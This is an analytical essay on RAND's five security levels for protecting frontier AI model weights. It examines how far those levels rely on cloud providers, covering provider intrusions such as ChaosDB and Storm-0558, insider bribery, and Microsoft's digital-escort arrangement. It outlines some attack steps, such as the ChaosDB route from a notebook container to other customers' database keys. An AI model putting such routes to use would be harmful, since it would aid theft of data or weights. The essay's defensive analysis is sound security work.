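# Where RAND's Five Security Levels for AI Model Weights Stop Trusting the Cloud Provider

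## The five security levels and what it means to trust a cloud provider

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and they encode its abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the restrictions set by its developer, the company that trained it. Many developers keep their weights on machines rented from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that rents out computing in its own data centres. The largest providers are called "hyperscalers". Any plan for protecting the weights therefore involves assumptions about the provider, including its staff, systems and legal position, even if nobody has written them down.

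*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) provided a common vocabulary for such plans. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. Five of the six authors worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at the security company Pattern Labs. RAND announced the report in its May 30 newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), and revised it lightly in June (RAND, 2024). The levels are still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses the name of the highest level and lists the report as its first reference.

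The RAND report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the best of their time. It does not cover sabotage, outages or misuse of a model through its ordinary interface. Nevo and colleagues focused on weights because training is expensive and running a stolen model is cheap. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to process about 750 words once someone has the weights.

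*Securing AI Model Weights* is also written mainly for AI developers. It covers measures that developers can take themselves and sets aside what governments or the wider research community might do. The framework therefore gives cloud providers no duties of their own. It treats a provider's service as something the developer buys, so any demand on the provider has to be made through the developer's choice of service and contract. The report considers five settings: training, research, internal use, public access through an online interface, and "on-premises" use, where a separate organisation runs the model. Only the last of these touches on who controls the machines.

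Most of the evidence is expert judgement. The authors interviewed 32 people according to the methodology chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in national security, six came from the security industry, four were independent experts who had once worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. No group was specifically for cloud provider staff, though the industry experts may have included some.

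### Attackers and levels

RAND's report sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time, money and prior access. Each security level is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Rough upper limit of the operation | Level and its goal |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
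| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000, own tools | SL2: likely thwarts most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and significant access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
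| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year, $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | SL4: likely thwarts most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

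Each class includes the capabilities of the classes below it, so OC4 can do whatever OC3 can. OC3 is unusual because it combines outside gangs with insiders, people who misuse access they hold legitimately. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment. It places these insiders "within the organization", but the definition alone does not settle whether a cloud provider's employee could be one.

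Each level is a goal, and RAND pairs it with a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that it estimates to be the minimum for a system that meets the goal. RAND offers the benchmarks as calibration and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) excerpts a safety framework in which one AI company aligns its own levels with RAND's goals and principles and expressly not with the benchmarks. On that reading, a company can claim a level without adopting every measure on its list. The cloud provider's place at any given level therefore depends on both the definition of the attackers and the list of measures, which may not agree.

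### How a measure reaches a level

An attack vector is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software to military takeover. For each vector, the experts estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed, and the authors converted these estimates into feasibility scores from 1 to 5. Each score covers a 20-point range, from a chance of up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5.

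A measure against an attack vector enters at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery, for instance, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so measures against it belong at SL3, where the benchmark first requires an insider threat programme. Getting an agent hired ("candidate placement") scores 1 for OC1 through OC3 and 3 for OC4, so measures against it would enter at SL4. Each benchmark also contains everything in the ones below it.

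The authors then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation to allow for how measures interact and for the need for further layers of defence when one fails. They describe this stage as general engagement with the experts' feedback "rather than a strict formulaic process". A reader can't safely infer from a score alone that a benchmark deals with an attack, or from a missing measure that the experts thought the attack impossible.

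The scores are also easy to misread, because the experts assumed a weakly defended victim, an average technology company with only SL1 protections. The exception was attacks that consist of beating one particular defence, where they assumed that defence was present. A score of 5 against such a company is therefore weak evidence of the odds against a developer that has reached SL4. At SL1, the weights are mainly in the data centres of standard cloud providers, so every score already assumes a cloud customer protected by its provider's ordinary guards and systems.

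A score of 1 still allows up to a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds, where success means progress towards the weights and not necessarily the whole theft. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance, five independent attempts would have about a two in three chance of at least one success.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as software flaws and stolen passwords. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and eavesdropping, which include many of the routes through a cloud provider. The report's totals are also inconsistent. Nine vectors in its table score 1 for the first three classes and higher for state operations, but the text gives the number as eight and the summary as "about a dozen". Seven of those nine concern buildings, hardware or people. If the scores are roughly right, the step from SL3 to SL4 adds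 the attacks for which a cloud customer depends most on someone else's guards, machines and hiring.

### Five points of provider access

RAND groups its measures under headings such as weight storage, physical security and access control, rather than by whether the developer or the provider runs them. In security engineering, a trust boundary separates the people and systems a design relies on from those it must withstand. The easiest way to find that boundary in a benchmark is to follow the weights through a rented machine.

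The weights are stored as an encrypted file. When the developer starts a server, the server sends a request to the provider's key management system to unlock the file's key. This system stores encryption keys and controls who may use them. It checks the request against the provider's records of accounts and permissions. If the request passes, the server decrypts the file and loads the weights into its processors' memory, where they ordinarily remain readable for as long as the model runs. The provider can interfere with this process at five points.

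Trusting a cloud provider includes trusting the physical security of its data centres, where a technician can pull out a disk, plug in a device or tap a cable. Encryption makes a stolen disk nearly worthless to someone without the key, but a running server is still exposed because its memory holds the weights and often the key. In *Lest We Remember*, a 2008 paper cited by Nevo and colleagues, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues recovered encryption keys from memory chips after cutting the power.

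The provider also buys or designs the chips and usually installs and updates the firmware, the built-in code that starts the machine and runs its components. Someone who alters that firmware may be able to read memory directly, start a modified operating system, or make the machine report that it hasn't been tampered with when it has. Many servers also have a small, separate management processor that keeps working while the main system is off. Operators use it to restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely.

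The host software runs above the firmware. A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, and the provider owns the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines on a physical server. Because the hypervisor allocates memory, whoever controls it can normally copy the memory of any virtual machine on that server, including model weights, or pause the machine and change its code. The customer's own software may not detect this. Some providers rent out whole physical machines without a hypervisor, but the firmware still belongs to the provider. Confidential computing is meant to keep the provider from accessing the customer's data by using hardware to encrypt or isolate it during use. RAND includes it at SL4 "when available".

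The account and identity system records who administers the customer's account and what each user may do. An operator with enough control over it can get in without tampering with a machine, by adding a user, resetting a login or issuing an access token and then requesting the file as the customer would. If the new permissions extend to the key, the file comes back decrypted and the log records an authorised request. An operator who also controls the logging service could delete that record.

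The fifth point is the key management system. In common designs, the master keys never leave tamper-resistant hardware, so an operator can't read them directly. But an operator who controls the rules for using those keys may still be able to have the system unlock the file's key. Some developers keep the master key outside the provider's cloud and release it only when they need it. This protects stored copies of the weights, but the weights are still readable in the provider's server memory while the model runs.

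Closing one of these points does little to secure the rest. Nevo and colleagues warn more generally that different kinds of attack can often reach the weights independently, so heavy spending against one does not make up for a gap in another. Lower layers can also compromise higher ones, since altered firmware can subvert the hypervisor, and the hypervisor can subvert whatever the developer runs on it. Still, different people have access to different points. A floor technician will rarely have authority over the identity system, and an engineer who maintains that system may never enter a data centre. A benchmark that closes only some of the points can therefore stop some of the provider's staff but not others.

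### Three ways of trusting the provider

A benchmark "trusts" the provider at one of these points if a developer could carry out every measure on the list and still lose the weights to someone who controls that point.

The benchmark sometimes explicitly lists the provider as a safeguard. At SL1, for example, the physical security measure is the provider's own data centre, including its guards. This makes sense at the lower levels. RAND observes that organisations gain various protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and that small and mid-sized organisations are probably better off relying on large, trusted platforms than on their own defences.

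Trust can also come from leaving the provider off the list of attackers, without anyone judging it trustworthy. RAND notes that the threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, so the level's goal doesn't require protection against a dishonest data centre employee, whichever company they work for.

The remaining way is harder to spot because it is part of measures that seem to protect against everyone. For example, if the provider runs the access logging service, the developer depends on the provider to record access by its own staff. Encryption has the same weakness when the provider manages the keys. One can test such a measure by supposing that someone hostile controls one of the five points and asking what the measure would still prevent.

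A security measure that works only if the provider is honest can fail even when the company means well. An intruder may get into its systems, someone may bribe one of its administrators, or a government may be able to compel its help. Anyone who reaches the weights through the provider in one of these ways is a provider-side attacker.

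## Intruders who reach customers through the cloud provider

An outsider who breaks into a cloud provider may gain much the same access as the provider's own staff. Nevo and colleagues do not list this separately among their 38 attack vectors, so it has no feasibility score of its own. Their examples of such breaches appear mainly under supply chain attacks, in which the attacker reaches the AI developer through one of its suppliers. That category has three vectors: services and equipment the developer uses, outside code it builds into its own, and vendors with access to its information.

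RAND's "Services and equipment" heading is very broad, and its description covers everything from processors, operating systems and code repositories to printers, chat software and the wiring in the walls. The description doesn't name cloud hosting, though a term like "ML infrastructure" could include it. But two of the ten examples concern Microsoft's cloud: ChaosDB, a flaw that researchers found in 2021, and Storm-0558, an intrusion in 2023. In a similar example from 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors, and reached 366 companies through Okta.

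RAND lists two related vectors under attacks on access control systems. One includes taking over an authority that issues credentials. The other is the theft of a secret that a whole system relies on, "even if that secret does not belong to the victim". Storm-0558 closely fits the second, although RAND lists it as a supply chain attack. The category an attack is placed in affects the security level at which a defence should first appear.

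### ChaosDB

In August 2021, Sagi Tzadik and Nir Ohfeld, researchers at the security company Wiz, found a way to get into other customers' databases from their own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The databases were on Cosmos DB, a service that Microsoft runs for its customers. RAND calls the incident "the ChaosDB attacks", but the known intruders were the researchers, who reported the flaw to Microsoft.

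Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes the route, which began with Jupyter Notebook, a feature that let customers write and run code on their data from a web page. This code ran in a container, a closed-off compartment on a larger machine. The code was meant to have only an ordinary user's permissions, but code written in the programming language C# ran with full administrator rights.

Microsoft had set up firewall rules to block the container from reaching its internal network, but it put them inside the container, where the researchers were now administrators. The researchers deleted the rules with a single command. They could then query WireServer, an internal service that supplies Azure's virtual machines with their settings. WireServer returned information about the Microsoft-owned host machine running the container, including certificates with their private keys.

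The researchers used those certificates to connect to Service Fabric, the software that managed the database service. They listed the applications running there and obtained the primary keys to other customers' databases. They could also reach the management software in several other regions over the internet.

Wiz compares a primary key to the root password of a traditional database. The company's first announcement, *ChaosDB*, explains that the key is long-lived and lets its holder read, change and delete everything. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, likewise described the resulting access as "complete and unrestricted" in *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021).

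A flaw in the Jupyter Notebook feature of Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB exposed several thousand customers, including Coca-Cola and Exxon Mobil, according to TechTarget's *Researchers discover critical flaw in Azure Cosmos DB*. Many may never have chosen the feature, because Microsoft had switched it on automatically for all Cosmos DB databases that February. Microsoft reported in *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021) that the flaw affected only a subset of the customers who had the feature. The company turned the feature off, searched its logs and found no unauthorised access apart from the researchers' activity. It also found that nobody, including the researchers, had used the flaw to access customer data.

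That finding is reassuring, but it depends on the provider's records. Customers who had already turned on diagnostic logging could make a limited check of their own. Even after Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, a primary key that someone had already copied could keep working until the customer replaced it, and Microsoft advised the customers it notified to replace theirs.

The host software was the first of the five points of provider access to fail. The barrier between one customer's container and the machine beneath it broke, and the management software on the other side could access other customers' keys. The fault in the host software therefore led to a loss of control over accounts.

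The same kind of failure could expose model weights even if they were encrypted at rest, meaning in storage. A developer would be unlikely to put terabytes of weights in a database like Cosmos DB, but services for storing large files also use access keys. If the provider's storage service encrypts the weights, it also decrypts them, normally for any request with a valid key, so a thief with that key would receive readable weights.

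If the developer encrypted the file before uploading it and kept the decryption key in a separate system, the thief's copy would be useless. Microsoft recommended firewall rules and private connections that refuse requests from outside the customer's network, which would make a stolen access key harder to use from elsewhere. These restrictions are less certain to help against an intruder already inside the provider's management systems.

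### Storm-0558

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 it read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US body with members from government and industry, investigated major cyber incidents.

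The intrusion depended on access tokens. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. Other services check the signature and let the user in without requiring the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make a valid token in another person's name.

Storm-0558 had such a key. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed because it had trouble strengthening its consumer key systems. The key should never have worked for business or government email, but it did because of a separate flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and the flaw together gave the group access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". Far more organisations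 were exposed than the 22 it is known to have entered.

Nobody outside the group is known to have learned how it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, among them a quantum computer that could break the encryption and an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it. Nine months later, it still didn't know how or when the group stole the key. Microsoft also didn't know when the group discovered that a consumer key would open business accounts, according to the findings quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024).

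The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, found the intrusion before Microsoft did. On June 15, 2023, its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alert they had written went off several times. The alert relied on a log of which mail items users had opened, which Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. The activity could have passed for normal, and the alert had produced false alarms before. Microsoft initially suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices and did not discover the forged tokens until June 26.

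The provider's log was accurate and useful here because the intruders could impersonate users but apparently didn't control the logging service. That complicates the worry about relying on a provider's logs, though the customer still had to pay for the log, write a rule to search it and take an ambiguous alarm seriously.

Even good detection might come too late for model weights. Storm-0558 could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Ending an intruder's access to a mailbox still protects future emails, but an intruder needs to copy model weights only once. Frontier models can take up terabytes, and a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second.

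In this case, the intruders compromised the provider's account and identity system. How they obtained the stolen key is unknown, so an earlier failure elsewhere may have contributed. The tokens in the known attack gave access to mailboxes, so the intruders could not have taken model weights with this key alone. But mailboxes can contain passwords and technical details that help with the next step of an attack, and RAND scores that help as a success.

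A stolen signing key that worked for file storage and key management would be much worse. The intruder could use it to forge a token for an engineer or automated service allowed to read the weights, then request the file and receive it decrypted, despite the encryption at rest. Requiring staff to log in with a physical security key wouldn't necessarily help, because a forged token lets the intruder skip the login.

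An outside key management system could stop this if it checked users' identities independently of the cloud provider. If it released keys to anyone with a token the provider's login system would accept, the forged token would work there too.

RAND also cites the breach of the software company SolarWinds, in which the attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud and used them to get into the cloud resources of affected organisations. RAND lists this forgery under flaws in encryption and authentication, but the wider SolarWinds attack under services and equipment. Very similar methods can therefore fall under different vectors, with different scores.

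### The level at which a defence is due

Under the rule that a defence belongs at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1, the scores that Nevo and colleagues give for the five relevant vectors lead to these results:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First level for a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
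| Code and infrastructure built into the codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | SL3 |
| Access to secret material undermining a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | SL3 |

RAND puts both ChaosDB and Storm-0558 in the first row, where OC2 attackers have a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, criminal syndicates 60 to 80 percent, and either class of state operation more than 80 percent. A defence against this kind of attack should therefore appear at SL2.

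The experts scored a vector that includes office printers and chat software as well as cloud providers, and a weak supplier of either could account for much of the result, so their scores are not the odds of breaking into Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It would be just as reasonable to count a cloud provider as a vendor with access to information, and the same rule would then give SL3. Treating Storm-0558 as the theft of secret material would also give SL3.

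The two cases suggest different answers about how capable the attacker has to be. Storm-0558 looks like a state operation of at least OC4. Security researchers have followed the group for more than 20 years, and industry links it to the 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security firm RSA. This case alone might justify leaving the whole problem to SL4.

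The ChaosDB flaw makes it harder to justify the view that only states can reach customers through a cloud provider. Microsoft credited two researchers with the discovery and dated their activity to August 7 to 13. Wiz called the flaw trivial to exploit. Two specialists at a security company are more than the one broadly capable person in RAND's description of OC2, but they are far closer to that than to a state intelligence service. Lapsus$ also weakens the view. At least some of its members were teenagers, and besides Okta, it obtained sensitive information from Microsoft.

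This evidence doesn't give a success rate, because researchers who look for a flaw and find nothing seldom write about it. Provider breaches are also only part of the danger in the cloud. RAND cites a Google Cloud report in which weak passwords were behind nearly half of all security incidents on customers' accounts. Google has an interest in attributing incidents to customers, but many other incidents in RAND's appendix also began with customers misconfiguring their own storage.

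The scores may also understate the danger because each one describes a single operation against a single target, while a breach of a cloud provider can expose thousands of customers at once. An intruder might break into the provider for reasons unrelated to AI and only later notice that a developer's files are within reach. This is another reason to take the SL2 result seriously, because SL2's goal includes protecting against untargeted professional attacks.

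On paper, the SL2 benchmark includes a defence. Suppliers must meet the developer's security requirements, and the developer's security team must review every new supplier. This could help, because the Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and a careful customer might have noticed the difference.

Still, an ordinary supplier review probably wouldn't have uncovered either failure. An automatic change turned on the Cosmos DB notebook for everyone, and a review of new suppliers would have missed it if the customer had signed up earlier. The signing key became overdue for retirement years after many customers had chosen Microsoft. Published information wasn't reliable either. In September 2023 Microsoft announced a likely cause of the Storm-0558 intrusion. It acknowledged to the board in November that the statement was inaccurate,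 but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Few AI developers could question a provider as thoroughly as a government inquiry that had Microsoft's full cooperation.

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a different state-backed attacker had accessed its corporate email, source code and internal systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not investigate that breach but cited it as one reason for judging Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

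A supplier review can make a breach less likely, but it doesn't limit what an intruder can take from inside the provider. Encryption at rest can, if the intruder can't reach the decryption key. The SL2 benchmark requires a key management system and gives a Google service as an example, but it doesn't require the system to be separate from the cloud that stores the weights. A developer could therefore follow both the supplier review and encryption measures and still lose its weights to someone with a forged token. Confidential computing, which is meant to protect data in use, appears only at SL4, although by RAND's scores attackers can start coming through suppliers at SL2.

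## Rogue administrators and data centre staff

Some of a cloud provider's employees already have the access an intruder would have to break in to get. How much harm one of them could do depends on their job.

### What each job can reach

Site technicians replace disks, cables and failed servers inside a data centre. According to RAND, attackers with physical access to a machine can gain meaningful access to its data in most cases. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because someone at the machine may be able to leave behind a device or program that captures keys when a legitimate user next logs in. Old equipment is a simpler risk. Several companies have thrown out hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

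The technician's main problem is finding the right machine. In a hall shared by many customers, the servers look alike and the technician may not know whose data is where. A developer that fills a whole building with AI chips loses that protection.

A host administrator keeps the servers and their hypervisors running, usually remotely. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Anthony Liguori of Amazon Web Services (AWS) writes that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. That includes the memory holding the readable weights, and one administrator may have the same access to thousands of servers. Removing the weights is harder than reading them, because a large model can be spread over several servers and copying terabytes creates traffic that someone might notice.

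An engineer on the identity or key service could request the weights as the customer would, without access to the server. But engineers who write a key service's code can't necessarily operate it. Stealing the master keys would usually mean breaking into tamper-resistant hardware. RAND's experts scored that attack at 1 for the first three attacker classes and only 2 and 3 for the two classes of state operation.

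A firmware engineer has the least direct access to any one customer's files but could affect the most machines, because a single update goes to many servers. A malicious change would have to pass colleagues' reviews and tests, and the attacker would still need a way to collect the weights afterwards, so this kind of attack suits a patient intelligence service better than an employee with a grudge.

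### The attack vectors that fit provider staff

Five of the 38 attack vectors in the RAND report describe what a cloud provider employee might do or how an attacker might recruit one, although none is called "cloud provider employee". The table gives the scores from Nevo and colleagues and the first level at which their rule would require a defence.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First level for a defence |
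|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |

RAND's examples of vendors include consultants who help configure servers, specialists who manage a company's cloud spending and contractors who handle security alerts. A cloud provider that stores and runs the weights has more access than any of these. RAND's examples of the same attack vector include the theft of records on tens of millions of people from the US government's personnel office, where the attackers used a login stolen from a subcontractor.

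RAND lists maintenance, cleaning and support staff under direct physical access, including those whose work gets them into the room but doesn't involve the sensitive system. In one of its examples, attackers posing as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed keyloggers, which record what people type, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

Bribery scores much higher than either, at 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate. Part of the reason may be that recruiters can hide who they are, posing as a company paying for a product trial or as someone who shares the employee's political views. The vector also includes people who already have a grudge or a cause, so a recruiter may not need to pay anyone.

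Extortion can start with a small favour, such as copying a file, after which the recruiter threatens to report the employee for doing it. Candidate placement, in which a state gets its own agent hired, takes longer to prepare. But many employers look for similar qualifications, so the state can use agents it trained years earlier to join a different company.

A cloud provider differs from the average technology company assumed in the scores, and some of the differences lower the insider risk while others raise it. Only a small part of its huge workforce can reach a given customer's machines, and the largest providers probably watch those people more closely than an average company would. But a developer can vet its own staff and notice when one of them is in trouble, whereas it will never meet most of the people who maintain the servers it rents.

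Each score in the OC3 column represents whichever OC3 attacker is best at that attack, so a 4 for bribery may reflect what an organised gang could do rather than what a disgruntled technician could do alone. Still, the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. SL3 may or may not count a provider's staff as insiders, depending on how one reads that level's definition and measures.

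### Emergency access

RAND separately warns about "break glass" access, which is a way into a system for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. Experts told RAND that even where a system has several layers of encryption and access control, a few people may still be able to reach everything, including all the relevant encryption keys. These people could, for example, work in DevOps (the staff who build and run software systems), the legal department or law enforcement.

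*Securing AI Model Weights* treats this access as a particular concern because it bypasses many defences and often reaches material that is hard to get at any other way. Some of the people who have it also know little about technology, which makes them easier targets.

RAND doesn't say whose staff it means. The warning ends a passage on stolen credentials that mainly concerns the AI organisation's own employees, so it more naturally refers to the developer's staff. But the reasoning applies just as well to a cloud provider, which has lawyers who respond to court orders and may need an emergency way in when its identity system fails. The warning is best read as covering both. A developer could close its own emergency route and still be exposed through one at the provider that it doesn't know about.

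In that passage, RAND is mostly worried about an outsider taking over a powerful account. It scores the expansion of illegitimate access, which includes moving from a minor account to a more powerful one, at 5 for OC3 and above. A dishonest employee who already has break-glass access does not need to make that move. A related vector, less secure ways of logging in, includes urgent access without the usual authorisation. RAND scores it at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for OC1 to OC5 respectively.

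### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The data on these systems was sensitive but not classified, and some of it directly supported military operations. The department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle it. Microsoft's workforce is global, so it used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, to work on the engineers' behalf.

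An engineer in China would file a ticket for a job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix. An escort picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly explained the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system.

One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month, according to one of them. It advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement, and listed specific technical skills as "highly preferred". The escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

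Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, agreed that an escort would not know if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and said the arrangement at least provided "a recording and a witness". US government guidance on maintenance at government sites had already called for technically qualified escorts.

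Cost was one reason for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials, said the Defense Department had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He considered that too expensive, and escorts became "the path of least resistance".

Microsoft responded that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems and that it trained the escorts. It also pointed to automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox. The company maintained that it had told the government about the escorts. In August, however, ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China.

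Within days of the first article, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud, ProPublica reported. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in another government cloud. In late August, according to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about".

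In September, the department restricted work on its cloud systems to people from "non-adversarial countries". ProPublica reported that the new rules also require escorts to be technically qualified in whatever they give access to. Providers must log the commands, along with the identities and countries of origin of both the escort and the engineer.

Congress included a ban in the annual defence law, which President Trump signed on December 18, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). ProPublica describes the ban as covering anyone based in China and other adversarial countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, which summarised the bill for government contractors before it became law, describes it as covering citizens of "foreign countries of concern". A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would fall under only the second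 description.

ProPublica did not establish that any of the escorted engineers had stolen or altered anything, and wrote that it was difficult to know whether one had ever carried out an attack. The case is therefore useful mainly as evidence about access and supervision.

A remote engineer without a login can still decide what runs on a machine if the person with the login can't judge the commands. Microsoft's point about direct access may have been accurate, but it didn't address this problem. The escort from Insight Global thought someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before the update did damage.

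The case also shows that even a customer like the Pentagon may know little about its provider's staff. A spokesperson for the Defense Department's IT agency at first couldn't find anyone who had heard of the escorts. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, hadn't known about them either. He and another former member of the Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't recall the board discussing escorts during its inquiry into Storm-0558, and the board's report didn't mention them.

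Some people had raised concerns, including Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor who complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. The IT agency's inspector general passed the complaint to management and closed the case.

Other clouds may not work this way. ProPublica couldn't establish whether other providers to the government used escorts. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle didn't respond. The escorts existed only because the Defense Department had a rule about who could handle its data. A developer renting ordinary commercial servers would have no such rule unless it negotiated one, so a foreign engineer might work on them without an escort.

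Erickson saw no extra threat from Microsoft employees in other countries, but Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said that if he were a spy, he would see the arrangement as a way to get "extremely valuable access". Coker was concerned about a government using the engineers, which is a different danger from an employee acting alone.

### How providers limit their own staff

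Cloud providers recognise that their staff may be dishonest. Microsoft told ProPublica that it treats anyone with access to its working systems as a possible risk, whatever their role or location.

Separation of duties, a common defence, divides a dangerous task so that no single person can complete it. For example, the engineer who writes a firmware change can't also approve and release it. This works well against one dishonest employee, but two who cooperate can defeat it. It also fails if the second person doesn't understand what they are approving, which was the weakness of the escort system.

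Providers can also make staff ask for access each time they need it. Microsoft said that Lockbox involves a review by an employee in the United States but declined to explain how it works. Logs of what staff then do can discourage misuse and help investigators, provided those staff can't change the logs.

A more ambitious approach is to build servers that the provider's administrators can't log in to at all. AWS says it has done this with the Nitro System, launched in 2017, which is the hardware and software beneath its modern rented servers. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands. The system checks who gives each command and logs it, and no command gives access to customer data.

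This demands much less of a supervisor than escorting does. An escort had to judge whatever an engineer sent, while a Nitro host should reject anything outside a fixed list. The design is also meant to remove the power that makes a host administrator so dangerous on an ordinary hypervisor.

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design in the last quarter of 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review focused on specific security claims AWS had made. Liguori lists seven claims that the review supported, including that employees have no way to log in to a host, put code directly onto it or read customer content on its encrypted storage. NCC Group found no gaps, "as a matter of design", that would undermine the claims.

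An architecture review examines whether a system would meet the claims made about it if the company built and ran it as described. It gives much less assurance that every server in every data centre matches the description. AWS also chose the claims and commissioned the review, though the findings were issued in an outside firm's name.

Under the seven claims, customers still have to trust some of the provider's staff. None of the claims directly addresses a technician who tampers with a server's hardware. Hosts run only software that AWS has tested and signed, and an automated service installs it. This stops administrators from installing their own programs, but customers still rely on the people who write, test and sign the official software. Someone who corrupted that process could reach many hosts at once.

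AWS has since claimed that staff also have no access to customer content in several other services, including its key management service, which would address the risk from key service engineers. It also hired NCC Group to review Amazon EKS, a service for running customers' software in containers. In a presentation, AWS (2026) describes its progress as running from hardware isolation to "mathematical proof of correctness" and lists a new technical paper open for public review. Such a proof can show that software meets its specification, but it can't rule out a technician tampering with the machine.

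### What a customer can check

A developer can check its own side fairly well. It can see which of its accounts may read the weights, confirm that its storage is encrypted, and search the logs for unexpected requests. It can also read the provider's design papers and find out what an outside reviewer examined. According to AWS, its service terms now include the limits on staff access. A customer would therefore have a legal claim if AWS broke them, though compensation wouldn't undo the theft of a model.

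AWS offers isolated compartments called Nitro Enclaves, which can produce a signed report of the software running inside them. This process, called remote attestation, lets a customer confirm that the expected code is running before sending it a key. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends a similar method to customers that want to keep their own administrators away from sensitive data. But AWS designs the system that produces the report, so a customer using the report to check AWS is still relying on AWS.

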